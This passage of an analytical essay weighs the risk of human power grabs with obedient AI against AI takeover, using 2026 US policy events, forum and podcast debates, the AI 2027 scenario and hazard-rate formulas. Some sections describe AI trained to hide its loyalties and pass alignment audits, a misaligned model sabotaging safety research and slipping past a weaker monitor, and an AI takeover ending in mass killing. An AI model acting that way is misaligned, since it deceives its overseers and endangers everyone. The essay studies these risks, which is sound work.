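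To seize power at home, a president has to outmatch only the people in the country who could stop him, which takes much less than a worldwide lead in AI. He might be able to do this by controlling who gets the best AI. Making his opponents wait 30 days for each new model would probably make little difference at the old pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave them behind by what used to be ten months of progress. In a slow takeoff, he would therefore have to delay their access for much longer, or refuse it altogether.

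### Who controlled advanced AI in 2026

The US government gained more control over advanced AI in 2026, which affects who would be in a position to attempt a power grab. The government had security reasons for much of what it did, and its increased control is not evidence that anyone attempted one.

A June 2 executive order created a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government early access to their most capable models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

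The order said it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

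Critics with different politics called the result licensing in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued similarly in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in Lawfare. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But CNBC's sources said the administration had started deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

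The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may have had good reason to restrict Mythos, but worries that a president could use the same power for political ends. For instance, he could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. This hypothetical case shows how access could become unequal even when several companies have equally good models.

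The delay for GPT-5.6 was short. OpenAI announced the limited release on June 26, and Axios reported on July 8 that the government had cleared a broad launch. Even if AI were progressing at twice its old pace, those 12 days would equal less than a month of progress at the old pace. The secrecy of the government's framework is more worrying than the delay. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

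Secrecy also helps large companies. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right asked the government to publish the rules. An analysis in Just Security suggested looking at how the order could empower the White House and industry together. If it did, that would be a step towards the kind of partnership in the story of Apex, though without a merged national project.

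The armed forces were also preparing to use many more autonomous machines. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for its existing autonomous warfare group, which had started with $225 million. The Cipher Brief noted that the $54.6 billion was more than the entire request for the Marine Corps.

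Putting these machines under a single command could make them easier to misuse, because a usurper would need the cooperation of fewer commanders. It could also make oversight easier, because Congress could attach conditions to one budget and question one commander. The risk of misuse depends largely on how many people still operate the machines and can refuse orders. Nothing in the reported plans would make the machines obey the president over the law.

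Congress has some influence over the command because creating it requires legislation. But the officials in charge wrote that if Congress didn't act, the defense secretary could delegate his existing authority. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*, in June the Senate Armed Services Committee had advanced its own proposal for a robotics command. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether the autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Legislators can thus be involved from the start and still focus on risks other than a coup.

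At the same time, no single company controlled the most advanced AI. Center for American Progress describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clear leaders, and lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among other developers of frontier models. Having several developers makes it harder for one company to gain exclusive access, but it can strengthen a government's position, because a president who can choose among several good suppliers doesn't need the consent of any one of them. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a memo reported in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gave commanders 180 days to remove its products. The dispute had begun when Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such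 systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

Open-weight models spread access further and are difficult to recall. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government few legal ways to regulate such models. The courts may therefore prevent a president from monopolising AI, but the same rulings could make it harder to keep dangerous models from criminals.

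Open-weight models help opposition groups more when takeoff is slower. At the old pace of progress, a group whose model is six months old has a modest handicap. If progress were ten times as fast and the delay stayed at six months, the group would be five years' worth of progress behind, which is more than the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The group would also need enough chips. A newspaper could use a free model as an excellent adviser, but a government with large data centres could run millions of copies.

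Congress was slower to act than the White House. By August, several senators had written to the administration about the framework, and members had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address some of the problems. Two months is too short to judge how well a legislature can adapt. In a window of several years, Congress could hold hearings, pass a law and correct it after seeing how it worked, but in six months it might not get past the hearings.

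### Whether power taken early would last

80,000 Hours expects extreme concentrations of power to be hard to reverse. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. AI could keep enforcing a dictator's values after his death, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

These reasons hold only if the AI stays obedient, and stronger AI may not. The new ruler would therefore have to halt AI progress before alignment became hard, or work out how to align stronger AI, which nobody had done when he took over.

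Halting AI progress would be easiest for someone who dominated the world. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project with aligned AI and a decisive lead might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. A dictator with such a lead could impose his own ban. But a slow takeoff makes a worldwide lead less likely and most favours the head of a single country. He could close his own country's data centres, but without an agreement, foreign rivals might continue, and he might eventually face a country with much stronger AI or an AI that had escaped another government's control.

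Halting progress before AI could replace officials and workers could also leave him dependent on people, as Ghana's military rulers were. He would want AI capable enough to replace these people but still easy to align, and there may be no level of capability that meets both conditions.

If he let progress continue, he might face a lower risk of an AI takeover because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety. But a ruler who controlled only one country would still have foreign competitors. He might also have driven out the independent auditors, journalists and researchers most likely to tell him that his AI had become unreliable. If the AI then turned on him, it would already be running his army and government.

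A gradual coup leaves its leader less time to prepare for hard-to-align AI. If the window lasts six years and he needs four to take control, he has two left to stop AI progress or make stronger AI safe. Waiting longer to act would give him more machines and better evidence that they obey him, but less time before he could no longer rely on their successors.

If Davidson's step-by-step method of alignment keeps working, the ruler never faces this problem. He could keep improving his AI until he no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and nothing in the technology itself would end his rule.

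## Power grabs when takeoff is fast

In a fast takeoff, one AI project could move far ahead of everyone else within months, and its leaders could use that lead to seize power. But they would be relying on AI systems only weeks old, which are the hardest kind to check. They might put one in charge of an army because they believed it obeyed them, and find out too late that it didn't. A human power grab and an AI takeover could therefore look the same at first.

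### A large lead and little time to check it

Suppose two companies are three months apart when AI takes over their research, and progress then becomes 20 times as fast. If they stay three months apart, the leader will be ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument implies that the gap in months will shrink if both companies learn from the same discoveries. But once a company's own AI makes most of its discoveries, the company relies less on outside discoveries and can hide more of its own. 80,000 Hours thinks competitors might start their own intelligence explosions, but the leader could still keep its advantage if those competitors started far enough behind.

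The leading company's competitors may not be far behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two strongest trail it by only a month going into 2027. At 20 times the old pace, a one-month lead is still worth 20 months of progress, which might be enough to break into networks that the competitors' AI couldn't defend. But the plotter would have only about a month before the competitors had AI as good as the AI he started with.

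The same speed makes the AI hard to check. If testers spent six months watching a system, it would be behind by ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace when they finished. A plotter could keep using an older AI that he trusted, but his competitors would soon have a better one. He would probably have to let the newest AI do the work and use older AI to check it.

A plot could also outlast the window. If the window lasts six months and a plot takes four, only plots that begin in the first two months can finish while AI is still easy to align. Anyone who starts later might end up relying on an AI that doesn't obey them. If the window lasted six years, a four-month plot would be much less likely to run past the end of it. This is a good reason to expect a fast takeoff to mix human power grabs with AI takeover, but it assumes that alignment becomes hard. If alignment stays manageable,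 a fast takeoff gives the plotter a large lead and an obedient AI.

A fast takeoff favours people who already control the best AI, because factories take longer to build than software, even with superintelligent help. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and the rapid growth in robots and factories comes in 2028, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A president whose army had few robots couldn't replace his soldiers with them in a few months, so he would have to gain control of the leading AI project instead. The project's own leaders could try to hack the army's existing weapons.

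### How an attempt could end

The result depends on whether the AI obeys and whether anyone trusts it enough to try.

| | The leader attempts a power grab | The leader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI obeys** | A human rules, or the attempt fails | Nobody seizes power |
| **The AI only seems to obey** | The AI helps the leader win and later displaces him, or the attempt fails | The AI may still take over in some other way |

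If the AI only seems to obey, the coup itself could look the same as one with an obedient AI. Davidson told AXRP he thought this case worried people most, because they expect misaligned AI to seem aligned.

A power grab could also make an AI takeover more likely. Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, made this point in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong. A plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time, because most people would oppose the plot.

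Another participant in the discussion of Forethought's report listed what someone plotting a power grab would probably do. He would train advanced AI to hide its loyalties and pass every alignment audit. He would deploy it widely without proper safeguards and get one company's AI into the armed forces. He would also carry out his AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having them independently checked. A misaligned, power-seeking AI would benefit from all of these actions.

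Such an AI might even suggest the plot and recruit an ambitious executive, who might think that he had recruited the AI. The same participant described "divide and rule" as a classic strategy for an AI takeover, in which the AI gains influence by offering greedy people chances to gain power. He believed that the conquistadors had done something similar.

Secrecy would also remove some of the plotters' own protection against misaligned AI. Davidson told AXRP that the ideal conspiracy inside an AI company would include both the people who shape the AI's goals and the people who test it for misalignment. The first group could act alone if it could read the testers' code, because it could then teach the AI to pass their tests. But those tests are also meant to catch goals that nobody intended. Once the AI has learned to pass them, the plotters can't rely on a good result either, unless they have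 kept other tests that they never taught it to pass.

A failed or abandoned attempt may leave some of this danger behind. If executives put secretly loyal AI into military systems and then lost their nerve, the AI would still be there and could still deceive its testers. To have it removed, they would probably have to admit what they had done. But if someone discovered the plot early, the scandal might lead to much more thorough checks on all AI.

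### Whether a small doubt would be enough

On AXRP, Filan discussed the head of an AI company who has made an AI secretly loyal and is 95% confident that it has no other secret loyalty. Filan argued that the remaining 5% doubt should deter such a plotter.

Davidson replied that leaders who had already decided to deploy the AI at a similar risk wouldn't become much more worried about it because it was now loyal to them. He agreed that training it to be secretly loyal would teach it a lot about deception and that this was scary, but he didn't see why it would give the AI goals opposed to the company's.

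Filan answered that the plan requires the leaders to make the AI loyal and then give it more power than they had otherwise intended. He accepted that making the AI loyal might add little risk if the AI got the same amount of power either way, though he thought that succeeding was some evidence that the AI might already have had a secret loyalty of its own.

Davidson conceded the second part, since a coup would be much less likely to work if another company's AI ran half the military. But he expected companies to deploy their AI widely without much worry, in which case fear of misalignment would no longer deter a plotter. Filan agreed that if a coup required only 20% more deployment than the company had planned, the extra risk probably wouldn't change anyone's mind.

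The disagreement is therefore about how much risk a coup would add. Filan's point seems stronger in a fast takeoff, because a company's leaders might have to put a new system in charge of weapons within weeks to stage a coup, which is a much bigger step than releasing it to customers. In a slow takeoff, the company's AI might already run much of an army by the time its leaders considered a coup.

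### The leader's belief and the decision to act

Like Filan, 80,000 Hours expects worry about misalignment to discourage power grabs, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the worry has to be. The leader values his present life at 1, ruling at 3 and every other result at 0. If the AI is obedient, an attempt has a 0.5 chance of success. If *m* is the chance he gives to the AI being misaligned, he expects an attempt to be worth:

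0.5 × 3 × (1 − *m*) = 1.5 × (1 − *m*)

The attempt is worth more to him than his present life only if *m* is below one third. With Filan's figure of one in twenty for *m*, the attempt is worth 1.425, so he goes ahead.

A 5% doubt about the AI's obedience matters very little in this example. A leader who was certain that the AI was obedient would attempt a coup if he valued ruling at more than 2. With a 5% doubt, the threshold rises to about 2.1, so the doubt would deter only a leader whose value for ruling fell between those two figures.

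Filan could object that an AI takeover is much worse than an ordinary failed coup. A leader who values ruling at 3 would give up at a 5% doubt if he valued an AI takeover below −8.5. Someone who cared deeply about the rest of humanity might value it that low, but would be less likely to consider a coup in the first place.

The calculation uses the leader's estimate of the chance of misalignment, not the true chance. If the true chance were 60% and he believed it was 10%, he would expect an attempt to be worth 1.35 and would go ahead, although it was really worth 0.6. If the AI were perfectly obedient but he believed there was a 40% chance that it wasn't, he would expect 0.9 and not make an attempt. A warning of misalignment can therefore prevent a coup even if it is false, but misalignment he doesn't know about won't deter him.

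Davidson made a similar point about alignment research. He didn't think solving alignment would make a presidential coup much more likely, because a president who wrongly thought his AI was aligned would attempt one anyway. He made an exception for the case where everyone would otherwise have known that the problem was unsolved. Public evidence of AI misbehaviour may therefore help deter coups. The July incident, for instance, might put off a plotter even though the model that attacked real people showed no sign of a long-term plan of its own.

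The example also makes Davidson's reply to Filan easier to judge. If the leader is going to deploy the AI anyway and ordinary deployment is just as risky as a coup, his present life is worth 1 − *m*. An attempt is worth 1.5 times that, so he would attempt a coup at any risk below 100%. If a coup is riskier than ordinary deployment, as Filan argued, doubt can deter him. A leader who accepts a 5% risk from ordinary deployment would attempt a coup only if he thought its risk was below about 37%.

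### Overconfidence and fear of rivals

In a fast takeoff, people would have little time to observe the newest AI, so they would probably disagree about how far to trust it. Suppose five people could each attempt a power grab, and they put the chance of misalignment at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Their average estimate, 40%, is enough to deter the leader in the example, but the people at 20% and 30% would go ahead, and one of them might be enough to start a coup. The people most likely to act are those who think misalignment is least likely, whether or not they have good reasons.

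Competition could put such people in the lead. A company whose leaders trust their AI will spend less time checking it, so the company may overtake a more cautious rival. A plotter would also find it hard to correct his mistakes, because he can't ask many people whether the AI is safe to use for a coup. He may have to rely on the AI itself and a few accomplices who hope to share his power.

Rivals could make the leader in the example accept more risk. If he thinks there is an even chance that someone else will seize power if he doesn't, his present life is worth only 0.5 to him. He will then attempt a coup if he puts the chance of misalignment below two thirds, instead of one third. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. It also expects the higher stakes to make powerful people more willing to take risks.

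The participant who listed a plotter's likely actions also thought that the possibility of a human power grab would affect the race to build AI. The winner might gain personal control over everyone else, and the losers might be completely dominated. Both prospects give people more reason to hurry, and so to skip the work needed to find out whether the AI obeys.

Fear of rivals can also discourage a coup. Another commenter on Forethought's report pointed out that only one person or small group can win such a contest, so anyone who joins it will probably lose and would do better to team up with everyone else to prevent a coup. In the example, if rivals cut the leader's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, an attempt is worth at most 0.3, less than the 0.5 he expects from doing nothing. Fear of rivals therefore pushes someone towards a coup mainly when he thinks he can beat them. In a fast takeoff,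 the head of the leading project might think so for a month or two and see no reason to expect another chance.

### Whether a successful coup would show that the AI was aligned

If a coup succeeded and the AI kept following the new ruler's orders, people might conclude that alignment had worked. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the risk. Finnveden agreed that much less risk of AI takeover would probably remain after a coup, because it would end the race within that country, though not necessarily between countries. He also wrote that it "seems like alignment is working" if a coup shows that AI can take over a country on someone's orders and then give that person the power.

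Finnveden considered this strong evidence of alignment because a plotter makes it so easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. An AI that doesn't take the opportunity is probably well aligned and would have been unlikely to take over anyway. He therefore thought a human takeover would mostly replace a future in which nobody seized power, and disagreed with the idea that it would be equally likely to replace an AI takeover.

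A reply in the same thread raised three objections:

- **The international race.** Countries would probably go on competing recklessly, so ending the race within one of them might not help much.
- **A human figurehead.** If a misaligned AI had found it convenient to take over the United States with human help, it might go on finding humans useful for some time afterwards.
- **Neglected precautions.** Almost nobody wants a coup, and there are practical ways to prevent one, such as alignment audits and better security. A society that had let one happen had probably neglected basic alignment work too.

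Finnveden answered the first two by arguing that a country with a big lead might soon be able to end the international race as well, and that a leader who had staged a coup at home would probably be willing to do so. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close.

He also accepted that an AI might keep a leader in place who wrongly believed he was in charge, perhaps because this was convenient in dealings with other countries. Finnveden thought that whether a human or an AI had taken over then depended on the definition. In the sense used here, it is an AI takeover if the AI is almost certain to end up in control and is acting on its own goals, even if a human still appears to govern.

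A leader's survival in office is weaker evidence that the AI is obedient if a misaligned AI would probably keep him as a figurehead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people thought before the coup that there was a 70% chance the AI was obedient. If a misaligned AI would keep a human leader in place only one time in ten, his survival should make them about 96% confident. If it would do so nine times in ten, they should be only about 72% confident. And if the coup itself suggests that the country had neglected alignment, they should perhaps start from 50%, and in the nine-in-ten case his survival would then raise their confidence only to about 53%.

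An AI would have most reason to keep a human ruler as a figurehead while it still needed people to run power stations, build machines or reassure foreign governments. A fast takeoff could make this stage more likely, since AI might become far cleverer than the ruler long before it could do without human workers. If the AI still obeyed the ruler once it no longer needed him, he would have much better evidence of its loyalty. But if it turned out to be disloyal, he would find out too late to do anything about it.

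### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. They say they wrote it by repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next. A scenario can show how these outcomes might come about, but it isn't evidence that they will.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do its research and by autumn 2027 is making years of progress in weeks. Its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly misaligned. An older system, Agent-3, monitors it but isn't clever enough to understand everything Agent-4 does. Agent-4 also handles much of the company's cybersecurity.

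Agent-3 eventually notices that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Tools that look for suspicious patterns inside Agent-4 suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But these tools are known for false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. After someone leaks the warnings to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

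In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none of it appears. Officials come to depend on its advice, and Agent-5 spreads through the government and the armed forces. In 2030, when AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon.

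Lifland told AXRP that the AI in this story is in no rush, because it wants to be extremely confident that it could survive on its own. People see about two years of good behaviour after they have effectively lost control, and they grow more confident with each uneventful week. Nobody stages a coup in this ending, but a usurper who relied on Agent-5 would have seen the same misleading evidence.

In the other ending, two votes change and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. Agent-4 is just as misaligned, but this time investigators find proof of it and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to older models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. The president makes competing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips from 20% to 50%.

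The first of the new models is still misaligned, but people would quickly notice if it plotted against them. Some members of the committee begin to fantasise about taking over the world. Some who could try have moral objections. Others worry that their allies or the AI would betray them, so Filan's deterrent has some effect. Because the AI's reasoning is readable, a secret loyalty is also much harder to hide. The committee agrees that all its members must approve changes to the AI's instructions and can see one another's conversations with it.

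These rules prevent a power grab within the committee, but the committee as a whole still controls the AI. Its 10 to 20 members allow a mostly fair presidential election in 2028. Later they must either give up their power to democratic institutions or use the AI to keep it, and the scenario leaves both possibilities open. The government set up the committee through official channels, so its control isn't initially a human power grab, but it would become one if the members used the AI to subvert elections or end democracy. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

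The AI 2027 team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown to solve, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic. In the published good ending, OpenBrain's researchers have too little time to be sure their later models are aligned, and the models are aligned by luck. A committee member who decided to seize power would be relying on the same luck.

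## Calculating risk from the length of the window

A slow takeoff gives a usurper more months to act than a fast one, though each month may be less dangerous. A simple formula can combine the danger per month with the number of months. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI-enabled power grabs, so the rates and times in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### Risks that build up and risks that come all at once

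Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid hitting Earth, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a medical comparison to illustrate both risk that builds up over time and risk that is taken once. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying each day without surgery, and these chances add up. The operation carries a much larger risk than a day of waiting, but the patient faces it only once.

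Human power grabs are mostly a state risk, meaning that the risk accumulates for as long as the window lasts. While AI is obedient and strong enough to help someone seize power, a leader who doesn't act this month could still act the next, and each new leader might be more willing to try. But some of the risk may come in steps. When an army first puts its machines under one command, or a company first gains a decisive lead, someone may get a one-time opportunity. That part of the risk could be about the same whether the window lasted six months or six years.

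Alignment failure is closer to a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classifies the creation of superintelligence this way. Risk would rise sharply when superintelligence appeared and then probably stop accumulating, because either a catastrophe would already have happened or the superintelligence could prevent others.

However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the loss of human control over AI as a mixture of state risk and step risk. An AI already in use is a state risk, because it has more chances to act against its developers the longer they use it. Training a stronger AI is a step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan's main example assumes that each accounts for half the danger. If AI passes through the same levels of capability more slowly, the state risk grows and the step risk stays the same, unless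 safety researchers use the extra time to reduce both.

A slow takeoff therefore adds more clearly to the risk of a human power grab than to the risk of alignment failure.

### The basic formula

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per unit of time that a power grab succeeds, given that none has succeeded yet. Suppose it is 2% a year and the window's length, *W*, is five years. Multiplying the two gives a total risk of 10%, which is slightly too high because it includes the risk from later years even if someone has already seized power.

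It is easier to calculate the chance that nobody succeeds. If we divide the window into *n* short periods, the chance of getting through one of them safely is 1 − *hW*/*n*, and the chance of getting through them all is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the periods become shorter, the result approaches exp(−*hW*), which means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*hW*. Therefore:

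chance of a power grab = 1 − exp(−*hW*)

If the window lasts five years and the hazard rate is 2% a year, *hW* is 0.1 and the chance of a power grab is about 9.5%. The chance is the same for a six-month window at 20% a year, because 0.5 × 0.2 is also 0.1. A shorter window is therefore no safer if the hazard rate rises in proportion, and a large lead in a fast takeoff could raise the rate a great deal.

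The hazard rate, *h*, is the rate of attempts multiplied by the fraction that succeed. If the rate of attempts is 10% a year and one attempt in five succeeds, *h* is 2% a year.

Different groups may also have different windows. Suppose a president has a three-year window with a hazard rate of 1% a year, and the leaders of an AI company have a six-month window with a rate of 4% a year. If neither group affects the other's chances, the total hazard is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, which gives about a 4.9% chance that one of them seizes power.

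The length of the window matters less if some of the risk comes from a one-time opportunity when the window opens. If there is a 5% chance that someone seizes power at that point, and a hazard rate of 2% a year after that, the total chance is 5.9% for a six-month window and 14% for a five-year one. A window ten times as long therefore has little more than twice the risk.

### Time to prepare

The basic formula lets a power grab succeed on the first day of the window. If every attempt needs a preparation time, *P*, that must fall within the window, only the remaining time counts:

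chance of a power grab = 1 − exp(−*h*(*W* − *P*))

If the preparation time *P* is at least as long as the window, the chance of a successful power grab is zero. A plot that takes a year to prepare can't succeed within a six-month window, however high the hazard rate is after preparation. A five-year window leaves four years after preparation, which gives a 7.7% chance at a hazard rate of 2% a year. Preparation time is therefore one of the best reasons to think that slow takeoff makes human power grabs more likely.

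A leader may have done much of the preparation for a power grab before the window opens, and AI could speed up the rest. If preparation still takes up four months of a six-month window, two months remain, and a hazard rate of 20% a year gives a 3.3% chance of a power grab, compared with 9.5% over the full six months. The rate would have to be about 60% a year for the chance over two months to reach 9.5%.

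The formula leaves out plots that outlast the window, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody attempts a power grab. Some of the omitted plots could end in an AI takeover.

### When the hazard rate changes

A constant hazard rate is unrealistic if institutions adapt. Suppose the rate starts at 5% a year and then decays at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, which halves it about every 17 months. With *h*₀ as the starting rate and *d* as the rate of decay, the formula becomes:

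chance of a power grab = 1 − exp(−(*h*₀/*d*) × (1 − exp(−*dW*)))

With adaptation, a one-year window has a 3.9% chance of a power grab and a five-year window has an 8.8% chance, so five times the length gives little more than twice the risk. The fifth year adds only about half a percentage point. If the rate had stayed at 5%, the chances would have been 4.9% and 22%.

Adaptation matters most if the window stays open indefinitely because alignment never becomes hard, which Davidson thinks is possible. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of a power grab reaches 63% after 50 years and keeps rising towards certainty. With the decaying rate, it never exceeds 9.5%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about technological catastrophes in general. If technology stops advancing while some danger remains, and nothing else reduces that danger,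 a catastrophe is inevitable. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough.

The rate could also rise, for example if an army replaces more of its soldiers with obedient machines every year. If the rate starts at 1% a year and grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of a power grab is 1.3% in a one-year window and 20% in a five-year window, or about 15 times as high.

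In Gan's example of losing control of AI, the hazard rate rises much more steeply, from about 0.5% a month to 120% a month over an 18-month takeoff, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A hazard rate can exceed 100% because it isn't a probability, and a month at 120% would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe. If the hazard of human power grabs rose similarly, an extra year early in the window would add little risk, but an extra month at the end could add a lot.

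### When slow takeoff raises the risk

If AI progresses ten times as fast throughout the window, the window is a tenth as long. The total risk then rises if the hazard rate increases more than tenfold and falls if it increases less than that.

| Takeoff | Length of window | Hazard rate | Chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 years | 2% a year | 9.5% |
| Ten times as fast, with 5 times the hazard rate | 6 months | 10% a year | 4.9% |
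| Ten times as fast, with 10 times the hazard rate | 6 months | 20% a year | 9.5% |
| Ten times as fast, with 20 times the hazard rate | 6 months | 40% a year | 18% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the same rule for risks that come from developing new technology, though they don't model human power grabs. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers the total risk if the hazard rate rises less than in proportion to speed, raises it if the rate rises more than in proportion, and leaves it unchanged if the two rise in proportion.

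Preparation time makes slow takeoff riskier relative to fast takeoff, because a short window may leave no time for a plot, while adaptation makes it relatively less risky, because the hazard rate falls over time. In the example where the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and decays, a five-year window has an 8.8% risk. A six-month window with the same rate of decay has the same risk if the hazard rate starts at about 21% a year, which is only about four times as high even though the window is a tenth as long.

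This comparison assumes that institutions adapt by the same amount each year however fast AI improves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on their own schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. The safeguards keep the total probability of catastrophe below 100% if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes inevitable if it advances fast enough. The same may be true of courts and legislatures, since elections and hearings won't happen ten times as often just because AI is improving ten times as fast. If officials could use AI to respond faster, institutions would lose less of the benefit of adaptation in a fast takeoff.

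The claim that a slow takeoff raises the risk of a human power grab is most convincing if plots take a long time to prepare, institutions adapt slowly and a fast takeoff doesn't give anyone an overwhelming advantage. A fast takeoff is riskier if a sudden lead raises the hazard rate by a larger factor than the window shrinks. It can also be riskier if institutions would remove most of the danger in the first year or two of a slow takeoff but wouldn't have time to do so in a fast one.

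Even if a slow takeoff raises this risk, it could still be safer overall. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the danger of waiting with the danger of launching superintelligence. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the hazard rate of waiting.

Suppose the only danger of waiting is a human power grab, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, and superintelligence has a 70% chance of being safe if developers launch it now. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises that 70% chance above about 71.4%. This calculation assumes that a human power grab and an AI takeover are equally bad. Someone who thought an AI takeover was worse would be willing to wait for a smaller improvement.

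### Which numbers could come from evidence

Forecasts of the gap before superintelligence, a related period, give some idea of the window's length. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that this gap will be less than 2 years, a 50% chance of less than 10 and a 75% chance of less than 50. If the window were as long as this gap and the hazard rate were 2% a year, the chance of a power grab would be 3.9% for 2 years, 18% for 10 and 63% for 50. Uncertainty about the window's length alone can therefore change the estimated risk sixteenfold.

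Records of past coups could help researchers estimate what the hazard rate would be without AI. Researchers could count how often people attempted coups in countries with similar institutions, and how often they succeeded. The records might also show how long plotters took to prepare, although the data would omit plots that nobody discovered. But past coups can't show how much obedient AI would raise the hazard rate, because past usurpers depended on human supporters. How quickly institutions would adapt is also largely a guess.

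Forecasters could estimate what can't be learned from the records, as they already do for misaligned AI. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe, and notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These forecasts differ widely, and none is about human power grabs.

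A single forecast of that kind would give only the total risk, without separating the hazard rate from the length of the window. It would be more useful to ask the same people for the chance of a power grab in a one-year window and in a five-year window. Answers of 5% and 22% would fit a roughly constant hazard rate, while 4% and 9% would suggest they expect institutions to adapt.

The hardest number to estimate is how much the hazard rate would rise if takeoff were faster. No takeoff has ever happened, so coup records and forecasters' past successes can't settle it. Yet this number largely determines whether a slow takeoff makes a human power grab more or less likely.

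## How slowdowns and safeguards change the window

Pausing AI development near human level would give alignment researchers more time, and they might use it to postpone the point at which alignment becomes hard. But if AI is already strong enough for a power grab, a pause also gives people more time to attempt one. It can therefore lower the risk of AI takeover while raising the risk of a human power grab.

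In the earlier example, where three years' worth of progress happens ten times faster than the old pace, the window lasts 3.6 months. If developers pause for two years in the middle of it, it lasts 27.6 months. If researchers also learn enough during the pause to keep AI easy to align for another year's worth of progress at the old pace, it lasts 28.8 months. Nearly all the added time comes from the pause itself.

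At a hazard rate of 2% a year, those two years would add about four percentage points to the chance of a human power grab. If a power grab and an AI takeover were equally bad, then for someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 3%, even eliminating that risk would not offset the increase. For someone who puts it at 50%, modest progress on alignment during the pause might be enough to offset it.

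### Pausing before the window opens or during it

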